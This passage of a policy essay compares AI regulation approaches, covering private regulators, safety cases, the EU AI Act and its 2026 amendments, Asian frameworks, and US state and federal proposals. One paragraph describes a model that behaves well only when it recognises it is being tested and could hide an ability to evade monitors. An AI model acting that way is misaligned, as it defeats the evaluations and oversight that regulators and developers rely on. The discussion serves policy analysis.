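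Competition could also make private regulators lenient, because companies have a reason to pick one that asks few questions, and a strict regulator may lose clients. New Zealand's private building certifiers, who were supposed to protect buyers from bad construction, are a worrying precedent. Hadfield and Clark rely on licensing, government audits and rules on competition to prevent this.

Those audits work better when the harm is common. A bank handles millions of payments, so the government could spot a lenient regulator from fraud figures within months. But suppose a strict regulator keeps each AI developer's chance of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year, a lenient one allows 1 in 500, and each has five clients. Over ten years, the strict regulator has about a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one about 90%. The government would most likely see two clean records, and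 the lenient regulator would probably be cheaper.

For the worst risks, the government would therefore have to audit the checking. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), suggests this can work. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just under the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less.

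A government could copy all three changes for AI by assigning reviewers, paying them from a common fund and having another team repeat some of their tests. But assigning reviewers would remove the customer's choice, and with it much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want. That loss seems acceptable where a failure would be catastrophic. Regulators that handle fraud and other frequent harms could still compete in an ordinary market, because their results would soon show which ones were bad.

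Ball's version is voluntary. A developer that opts in must meet a higher standard of care, which a private body checks, and in return is protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Careful developers would have good reason to join, but so would a careless one that found a lenient body, although Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. A developer that expected to fail could stay out and accept the risk of being sued. The scheme is therefore a poor way to find the worst companies, but it might still improve the others.

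### What could a developer get past each check?

A dishonest developer and an honest one with a mistaken belief cause different problems. The table compares them in general terms.

| Check | What a dishonest developer could do | What a mistaken developer could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measured proxy | Arrange the training or the test to get a convenient number | Dangers that the number doesn't follow |
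| Judgement-based threshold | Keep finding reasons why the model is not there yet | Its own optimism |
| Plan or safety case | Leave out bad results, or ignore the plan once it is approved | Any danger that nobody thought to include |
| Private regulator | Shop for a lenient one | Whatever the regulator also misses |

Compute is probably the hardest of these to lie about, because large numbers of chips leave traces in purchase records and electricity bills. But a developer can legally avoid a compute threshold by finding a more efficient way to train. A judgement-based threshold can take account of any new method, but a developer that controls the judgement never has to admit that anything has changed.

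Safety cases are better at catching mistakes than lies. Writing out the argument for the bank's overnight model exposed the problem with the drills, which an honest developer could then fix. But a developer that had quietly dropped its worst test results could present an equally tidy argument. A reviewer or private regulator needs the complete test records to notice the omission, so rules about information have to come before any of these methods.

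Combining the checks helps if they fail for different reasons. A regulator could use compute to decide which companies must write safety cases, then assign outside testers to try to disprove the weakest claim in each one. To get a dangerous model past these checks, a developer would have to hide its training or falsify its records, and also fool testers it hadn't chosen. A second safety case based on the same tests would help much less, because any error in the tests would affect both.

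A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could defeat this combination, even if its developer were honest. Its compute figure might be accurate, but the safety case, the outside tests and everyone's judgement would rest on misleading behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to agreeing here. OpenAI wants its first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and Kaplan wants direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring. Failing such a test would give a regulator a clear reason to stop a model's release, but passing is weaker evidence, because a model good enough at evading monitors might also be able to hide that ability.

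## Is the EU AI Act a set of rules or a set of goals?

The EU's AI Act combines several of these checks, including a compute threshold, written plans and, for some products, outside assessors. Companies will usually find it easier to work out whether the Act covers their product than how good the product has to be. Even so, people often call it the leading rule-based framework for AI. It runs to more than 110 articles, and the worst breaches carry fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

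### Four kinds of provision

Article 1 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lists several aims: a better-functioning internal market, wider use of trustworthy AI, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. Article 1 imposes no duties, so no company can break it, but courts can use it to interpret the articles that do impose duties. It doesn't rank its aims, so a company and a campaigner could both cite it in a dispute over an expensive safeguard. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, adds that AI should have "the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being". That aim is close to the flourishing that Allen and colleagues start from, but no article makes it a duty.

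| Part of the Act | What it fixes | Who supplies the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (Article 1) | Several results, none binding on a company | Courts and regulators, as they interpret the rest |
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Conduct, though some bans depend on harm | Mostly the legislature |
| Requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15) | Mostly results, with some fixed procedures | Standards bodies, then the provider |
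| Duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | A result, plus duties to test and report | A code of practice, then the developer |

The prohibited practices come closest to rules. For example, nobody may build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures of faces from the internet, and a developer can tell in advance whether its project does that. The ban on manipulative techniques is much less exact, because it applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Both count as prohibitions under Mingdong He's test, although only the first is a precise rule like a speed limit.

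The Act is also fairly exact about which systems are high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring, and Annex I lists laws on products, such as medical devices, that may contain AI. Some of the duties are exact too. A provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must keep its technical documents for ten years. But the central requirements are open-ended. The provider must reduce risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable", and must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively.

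### From "appropriate" accuracy to a signed declaration

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so Article 15 requires the software to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Robustness means coping with errors, faults and unexpected inputs. The article doesn't set a numerical threshold, and no single threshold would suit recruitment, exam marking and border control.

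The company can't just aim for the highest percentage of correct decisions. If 1,000 people apply and 100 of them are well qualified, software that rejects everybody is 90% accurate, because it correctly rejects the other 900. Software that shortlists 80 of the qualified applicants and 120 of the others is only 86% accurate, but far more useful. Somebody therefore has to choose a better measure, and decide whether the software must also do well on it separately for women, older applicants and other groups.

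The Commission has asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out this kind of detail. Their members are the national standards bodies of European countries. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects on which they are writing standards, including accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, risk management and human oversight. A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Its experts come from industry, universities and civil society, and join through their national bodies. Commission officials attend its meetings but don't vote or write the text.

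The Commission checks whether each finished standard matches the Act. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that links each clause to the legal requirement it covers. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets those requirements. Article 40, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, limits the presumption to the requirements that the standard covers.

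This presumption shifts the burden of proof. If the recruitment company has followed a harmonised standard on accuracy, an authority challenging the software has to show that it still falls short of the Act's requirement. Otherwise the company has to convince the authority that its own method is good enough. The standard is voluntary, so it works as a safe harbour alongside a broad duty, much like Britain's approved codes on workplace safety.

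The EU has written product laws this way since 1985, when it began limiting them to "essential requirements" and leaving the technical detail to standards. Legislators therefore don't have to write technical rules for every product, and companies can comply by following the standards or by using a better method.

The recruitment company then assesses its own software. It tests the software, assembles the technical documents, signs a declaration that the software conforms to the Act, and registers it in an EU database. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, might need an outside assessor, and their providers can avoid one by fully applying harmonised standards. So an official may not look at the recruitment software until employers have started using it.

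### A code of practice for the largest models

Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk had no harmonised standards to follow when their duties began in August 2025. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act allows them to rely on a code of practice until standards are available. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, independent experts drafted the code with comments from more than a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline.

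Imagine that a developer has trained a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The Act requires the developer to assess and mitigate that risk. The code's chapter on safety and security breaks this duty into steps:

- The developer writes a safety framework and follows it.
- It examines at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
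- It defines measurable tiers for each of these risks, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains which levels of risk it would accept.
- It tests the model, normally with help from independent evaluators, and adds safeguards until the risk is acceptable with a margin for error.
- It describes all this in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.

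The code doesn't specify the tiers. One developer might set its limit at a model that helps biology graduates complete 40% of the steps in making a known virus, and another might set it at 70%. The AI Office can question either choice, but the office's enforcement team has only 36 people, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. This approach is management-based regulation, as in California, but the code specifies more of what the plan must contain.

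The code sets exact deadlines for reporting incidents, while Article 55 requires only that reports come "without undue delay". A developer has two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The code is therefore close to the mix that Schuett and colleagues recommend, with broad duties on risk and exact duties on reporting.

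Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55 and show by other adequate means that it complies. Signatories can use the code to show compliance, but it protects them less than a harmonised standard would. The 2026 amendments to the Act describe codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and confirm that they create no presumption of compliance. The AI Office can accept adherence to the code as good evidence of compliance, but the law doesn't require the office to prove that a signatory has failed to comply.

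The amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal legal act. Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that in February 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry that covered the Commission's reasoning on whether to use that power. A complainant wanted formal approval so that the code would be valid throughout the EU. A harmonised standard for general-purpose models could still replace the code and create a full presumption of conformity.

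### The 2026 simplification

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties on Annex III systems and left most of the others in place. The Commission proposed these amendments in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted them the following June. According to the law firm Cooley, they entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties were due to begin.

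| Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Original prohibited practices | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Support for staff's AI literacy | Since 2 February 2025, weaker since July 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | Since 2 August 2026; systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 |
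| Ban on AI systems for sexual images of children or of people who have not consented | Since 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I | From 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

Late standards were a major reason for the delay. The recitals also list missing guidance and countries' failure to set up their supervisory authorities in time. In 2024 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, reported that the standards committees often struggled to agree on which new standards the Act needed and what each should cover. Legislators decided that enforcing the high-risk duties without those standards would cost companies too much.

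The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start once it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and by the new dates at the latest. The final law contains only the fixed dates. If the standard on accuracy is still missing in December 2027, the recruitment company will have to comply without a safe harbour.

The delay will also have effects after 2027, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin don't have to meet them unless their design changes significantly. Recruitment software that first goes on sale in November 2027 could stay on sale unchanged for years, while a rival product launched in January 2028 would have to comply. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged.

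Other amendments changed the kind of duty as well as its date. Companies originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and the law states that they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The duty is now to make an effort rather than to aim for a result, but it is no more exact than before.

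The new ban on sexual images is partly open-ended too. An app sold for removing people's clothes from photographs without their consent is illegal whatever safeguards it has. A general image generator is illegal only if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical modification, and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The developer of a general image generator therefore has to keep improving its filters as users find ways around them, even though the Act lists this duty among its prohibitions.

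### Is the Act too prescriptive?

Critics have complained since the first draft that the Act would hold back innovation. In *Achieving a ‘Good AI Society’*, Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021) reported the criticism that the EU put individual rights ahead of innovation, and added that the draft's very broad definition of AI could cover ordinary statistical software. They replied that clear regulation could also encourage ethical innovation.

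The complaint is most convincing about the Act's lists and procedures. The recruitment company must produce much the same documents whether it sells to five employers or five thousand, although the 2026 amendments let more small and medium-sized companies use simplified forms. Fixed lists also go out of date. The 2021 draft focused on systems with a particular use, so legislators had to add the duties on general-purpose models later. In May 2026 the Commission identified a possible gap in the rules on AI-generated sexual images, which the new ban filled.

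The complaint is weaker when applied to the technical requirements, because a requirement for "appropriate" accuracy can cover a kind of model that nobody had invented in 2024. The recitals to the 2026 amendments say that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected, but they attribute this to delays in standards and national arrangements, which would mean that companies had too little detail.

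Defenders can also point out that the EU changed the law in about eight months, but agreeing on new technical duties would probably take much longer. The main change was a postponement, and few politicians would oppose a ban on sexual images of children. Defenders have better evidence that large developers can work with duties like the EU's: in September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for independent assessments, incident reports and tests before deployment. The Next Web observes that well-resourced laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company might have to build a department to comply. So the request doesn't show that the Act suits small companies.

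### Should private bodies decide what "appropriate" means?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying's influence on the EU, objects to leaving the detail to CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) reprints its complaint that the organisations publish neither minutes nor a list of participants. It also argues that a few large technology companies dominate the work. This matters because a standard can contain political choices. For example, a committee that requires recruitment software to pass an accuracy test overall, but not for each group of applicants, is deciding how much unequal treatment to tolerate.

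In reply to an Ombudsman inquiry, the European Commission defends industry's role by saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the results. It cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But the Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's list of members omits their employers, so outsiders can't check the questionnaire or the claim that industry dominates. An "independent" expert could be a consultant with industry clients, so the campaigners want consultants to name their clients.

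Groups representing small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental interests also take part, with EU funding. A small-business group leads the working group on risk management and conformity assessment. The consumer group ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year, but this has to cover its work on standards for every kind of product. A large technology company could easily spend as much on AI standards alone.

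The Commission's strongest reply is that standards have no legal effect until the Commission approves them, and that member states and the European Parliament can still object afterwards. The Commission has refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as sufficient for the Act's rules on quality management, partly because the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk. The Act is concerned with harm, while international standards of this kind treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a company could meet them by protecting its own interests.

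This control is real but limited, because the Commission can reject a standard but can't rewrite its technical content, and each rejection would add to a delay that has already led to one change in the law. Under *Article 41*, the Commission can adopt its own "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It could make better use of this power by settling the few questions that are mainly about values, such as whether software must work equally well for every group, and leaving the methods of measurement to the committee.

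The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission's review of the standards was meaningful, but suggested ways to make the drafting more open. The public already has a right to see the finished standards. In March 2024 the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in their disclosure (Fortuna, 2024). The Commission argues that this right doesn't extend to drafts or minutes, because they aren't part of EU law. A rejected job applicant could therefore read the accuracy test that the software passed, but not the committee's discussion of why to choose that test.

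## How do other countries' AI frameworks compare?

If the recruitment company sold its software outside the EU, some governments would only give it advice, while others could order it to stop. The table compares four national frameworks and California's frontier law on five questions.

| Framework | Is a goal stated? | Who decides what it requires? | Is it binding on companies? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
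|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK principles (2023) | Five broad principles | Each existing regulator | No, though other laws are | Existing regulators | Nothing under the principles themselves |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act (2025) | Better lives and a stronger economy | The government, through a plan and guidelines | Only a duty to cooperate, with no fine | Ministries | Advice, and possibly public naming |
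| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | Protected rights, better lives and a competitive economy | The science ministry, then companies | Yes | The science ministry | Corrective orders and small fines |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Development and security together | The internet regulator and a standards committee | Yes | The regulator, before and after launch | Orders to correct or suspend a service, and penalties under other laws |
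| California's frontier law (2025) | Less risk of catastrophe | Each developer | Yes | State officials, mostly from documents | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

### Goals without penalties in Britain and Japan

The UK government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and the chance to contest a decision and get redress. Existing regulators were to interpret these in their own fields. For example, the medicines regulator would decide what safety means for software that reads medical scans, and the financial regulator would decide what fairness means for credit scores.

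The white paper said the government expected Parliament to later give regulators a duty to take the principles into account. In February 2024 the government asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI, and they did so that spring. Labour won the election that July and said it would seek to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill to do this by the end of 2025.

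British regulators have still acted on AI, using older laws. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited companies that sell AI recruitment tools. Some tools let employers filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names. The office made almost 300 recommendations. Its power came from data protection law, which already applied to the companies and carries large fines, so it would have had much the same power without the five principles.

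This arrangement works less well for frontier models, because no existing regulator is responsible for addressing the danger that a general-purpose model will help someone make a weapon. The UK's AI Security Institute tests such models, but it relies on developers' cooperation.

Japan's law of May 2025 aims to improve people's lives and develop the economy. It set up a headquarters under the prime minister to prepare a national AI plan. It requires companies to cooperate with government measures but sets no fines. Simpson's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker Highlights and Takeaways* calls the law light-touch and notes that the government can name companies that use AI to violate human rights. A recruitment company with Japanese customers would probably fear being named, since employers don't want to buy from a firm the government has accused of discrimination. A foreign company with few Japanese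 customers would lose much less business.

### South Korea fines the exact duties first

South Korea's act covers both ordinary uses and frontier models. Recruitment is one of its "high-impact" uses, so the company would have to tell people in advance that the product uses AI. It would also need a plan for managing risks, a way to explain results as far as the technology allows, and human supervision. Separate safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same number as in California.

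The duties on risk and supervision are broad, but most of the fines are for breaching specific requirements. The science ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to give the required notice, failing to appoint a local representative when a foreign company needs one, or disobeying a corrective order. If the recruitment company has a poor risk plan, the ministry can therefore fine it only if it disobeys an order to improve the plan.

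The order therefore matters much more than the fine. If a proper test of the software costs $200,000, the company would save $180,000 by skipping it and paying the fine, but it would lose the whole Korean market if it were ordered to stop selling the software. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the act took effect in January 2026, so nobody yet knows how strictly it will interpret the broad duties.

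### China's broad values and exact tests

China regulates particular AI services separately instead of through one AI law. Under its 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, providers that could shape public opinion must register, disclose technical details and protect their systems, according to CADE's *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions*. Later rules require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's data.

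China's 2023 measures on generative AI begin by requiring providers to uphold "core socialist values", avoid content that threatens the state, and take effective steps against discrimination. These duties are so broad that a company could not work out from the wording alone which answers its chatbot may give.

China's cybersecurity standards committee set much more exact tests in February 2024, and a national standard followed in 2025. Under the 2024 document, a company writes at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 at random. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

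The test sets only a minimum. A model could pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, but the provider would still be responsible under the 2023 measures if one of them reached the public. Providers whose services could shape public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register before they can expect to operate normally, and the Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were testing companies' models with their own questions. Since officials can delay a launch, companies have good reason to be more cautious than the test requires.

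### American states enforce companies' own promises

California, New York and Illinois require the largest frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington research institute, compares these three laws with six other sets of rules and proposals. All nine include four duties: having a framework, publishing at least part of it, assessing each model's risks, and reducing those risks.

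California's law has applied since January 2026. A developer's framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects model weights, and how it considers the risks of using a model internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

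In California, a developer breaks the law if its new model crosses a threshold in its framework and it releases the model without the promised safeguards. But if the developer first raises the threshold and publishes a reason in time, it may well have complied. Because the state punishes developers more readily for breaking promises than for making weak ones, a cautious lawyer has a reason to advise them to promise less.

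The parts that work like fixed rules are easier to compare.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside evaluation | Developer discloses whether it used one | Developer discloses whether it used one | Compulsory |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

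California and New York both dropped compulsory outside evaluation from their laws during negotiations, and CSIS reports fierce industry opposition to it in New York. Only Illinois kept it, while the other two states let developers choose whether to have an outside check. Stronger proposals had already failed in California, where in 2024 the governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and put duties on companies that rent out computing power.

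The compute threshold may be the weakest fixed part. New York and California use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below the threshold. A developer may therefore be free to ignore the broad duties just because its models use too little compute, although the largest developers publish frameworks anyway.

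The definition of a catastrophe can have a similar effect. In the state laws, it means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Two separate attacks that each killed 30 people would not qualify. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the first federal draft of 2026 left out the single-incident condition and required companies to report critical safety incidents even if no one had been harmed.

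In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the California law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law's approach as a way to collect evidence. Governments may lock in bad policies if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. So California trusts companies to design their own safeguards and gives officials some ways to check the companies' claims. This is a sensible way to start, but so far the state has trusted companies much more than it has checked them, because outside evaluation is optional. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves want the state to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

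California may soon go much further. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom proposed in November 2026 that the state be able to cap AI self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, said he would work with the legislature on the proposals starting in January. CSIS, whose analysis ends in June, had found that compulsory shutdown powers had lost support.

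### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law written for frontier AI. An executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary government testing of models before release, and five large developers have agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A White House body called the SI Force has since gone further, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

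In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a goal stated? | Less catastrophic risk, including from AI that improves itself | Oversight of the most dangerous development | Public safety and national security |
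| Who decides what it requires? | Mostly developers and their verifiers | The regulator, when it approves a model | The regulator, through safety standards |
| Would it be binding? | Yes, but without federal safety standards | Yes | Yes |
| Who would check? | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What would follow a breach? | The government could block the model | No approval, so no release | Civil penalties, a blocked release and liability for harm |

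The FRONTIER Act leaves developers the most freedom. One of its supporters, Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom, argued in a statement on an earlier version that freezing perfect rules in place won't work. He proposed a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes" (quoted in Capitol Releases). This is close to Hadfield and Clark's proposal for private regulators, and has the same weakness when harm is rare.

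The MONITOR Act is a licensing law, so how much freedom it leaves developers and officials would depend on how precise its approval test is.

The SAFE AI Act draft would take the most judgement away from developers. CAISI could require them to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain set levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Congress would give an agency the power to write and revise the exact rules, which suits a technology that changes faster than Congress legislates. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

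The outline its sponsors published in November also promises civil penalties and lets states adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override a stronger state law, which is a big change from the summer. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the first draft could override all three states' frontier laws. That draft's successor, the original FRONTIER Act, would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients.

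Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that from January Democrats will control the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. Both majorities are well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. Any of these bills would therefore need more Republican votes or President Trump's signature, and only the SAFE AI Act draft has a Republican backer. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

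### Are AI companies writing their own rules?

OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed federal rules of their own. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint includes a check before release, private assessors and liability for severe harms. In its comments on the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a non-profit, points out that CAISI's capacity would limit how well the check worked. If CAISI could properly test 10 models a year and developers wanted to release 20, it would have to either delay 10 or let them through without a proper test.

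The Institute for Security and Technology also questions the need for private assessors, since there are only about five frontier laboratories and the government might assess them faster and more independently. Its sharpest criticism is that the blueprint states liability as a single principle, with no "blanket safe harbor", and leaves others to turn it into a workable standard. A developer would know it might have to pay for a disaster, but not which precautions would count in its favour.

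Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside tests, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would be an exact rule, but somebody would have to decide which models are "much stronger".

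David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to control (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Anthropic had given critics some grounds for this criticism in October, when Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

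The charge fits the October draft better than the November plan. Government evaluators could find faults that Anthropic would prefer to keep private, and a waiting period would slow its own research. Depending heavily on the details, an established company might still gain, because its rivals would bear the same costs with less money. If officials copied Anthropic's existing framework into law, the company would already comply while others had to catch up. If government evaluators set the standard independently and only the largest developers had to meet it, Anthropic's advantage would be much smaller.

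### What 935 requirements can show

Digital Policy Alert tracks digital policy in more than 50 jurisdictions. Its November 2026 study of AI rules covers 84 laws and regulations in 19 jurisdictions, which it breaks down into 454 provisions and 935 requirements. Each law or regulation has about five provisions and eleven requirements on average.

Such a count is useful for finding gaps and common ground. If most jurisdictions require labels on AI-generated content but few require outside tests of frontier models, a database will show this much more reliably than a study of a few famous laws. Digital Policy Alert works from official sources and reviews each entry in two steps, so readers can be fairly confident that the laws it lists exist. Repeating the count every year with the same method would also show where governments are adding duties. *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, a 2025 paper that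 proposes a common way to classify AI laws, also argues for systematic comparison, because studies of single laws go out of date so quickly.

The total number of requirements can't show whether a country governs by goals or by rules. The EU's duty to keep documents for ten years and its duty to achieve "appropriate" accuracy could each count as one requirement, though a company could meet the first simply by storing the documents and spend years arguing about what the second requires. The general duty on British employers would add very little to a count, while the American nursing-home rules would have added more than a thousand. A total may also be higher only because a drafter split one duty into several sentences.

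Counts of laws may also leave out Britain's principles, which are not law, and the documents that specify what a duty requires. China's 90% test, for example, comes from a technical standard, and the details of California's duties come from each company's framework.

Agreement between countries on a duty is weaker evidence for it when their governments have heard from the same experts, because they haven't tested it independently. CSIS found that many of the same companies, researchers and campaigners had helped to shape the European and American frameworks. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's vetoed bill and then helped lead the work on the EU's code of practice.

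Two researchers could learn about goals and rules by separately sorting the 935 requirements with Coglianese's two questions and recording how exact each requirement is. Frequent disagreement between them would be informative, since companies would probably disagree about the same requirements. The researchers would then also need to record what happens to a company that fails to comply.

### Which reputations are wrong?

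A law's penalties are a better guide to how it works than its length or tone, which often shape its reputation. A law that lets officials punish a company for a bad result, even if the company followed every procedure, is goal-based in practice. If officials can punish only a missing document or a late report, the law is closer to a set of rules, however broad its opening article is.

By this test, China's measures on generative AI are more goal-based than their reputation for detailed control suggests. A provider is responsible for what its chatbot produces, even after the chatbot passes the tests. The measures also show a danger of governing by goals, because the goal of upholding "core socialist values" gives officials enormous room to decide what counts as a failure. The EU AI Act is also less rule-based than its reputation, since its fines can apply to high-risk systems that are not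 accurate or secure enough.

Britain and Japan are less goal-based than they appear. Both governments have stated goals for AI, but neither penalizes companies for failing to meet them. A British company that discriminates breaks older laws, some of which are quite specific. South Korea's act also sounds broad, but in its early years companies will probably focus on their duties to give notices and appoint local representatives, because breaches of those duties are the easiest to recognize.

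California's law leaves developers room to choose their methods but doesn't require them to reach any particular level of safety, so it is less goal-based than its reputation for flexibility implies.

The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which is the most goal-based provision in any of the American proposals. Depending on how Congress words it, a developer might have to pay for such harm whatever precautions it had taken, which would give it a reason to look for dangers that no rule mentions. Liability would not be enough for a catastrophe larger than the developer's assets, so the draft's evaluators and its power to block a release also matter.

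## What can international collaboration add?

A country's penalties mostly stop at its border, while AI models don't. A government could pass the strictest law in the world, and someone abroad could still attack its hospitals with a model from a country that has no AI law at all. Governments can reduce this problem by working together on four tasks:

- They can agree on a goal, such as keeping people in control of military AI.
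- They can make their national rules compatible, so that a company doesn't have to test the same product separately for every market.
- They can share evidence about what AI systems do and which safeguards work.
- They can verify that other governments keep their promises.

So far governments have agreed on many goals for AI and verified very little.

### Why goals are easier to agree on than rules

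A rule makes it clear who will have to change what they do. Suppose 20 governments want people to stay in control of military AI. A rule that an officer must approve every target would force some armed forces to give up weapons they already own, so their governments would probably refuse to sign it. All 20 could instead promise to keep humans "involved". An officer who studies each target for an hour would satisfy that promise, but so would one who approves 50 targets an hour, and perhaps one who approved the software last year and hasn't looked at it since.

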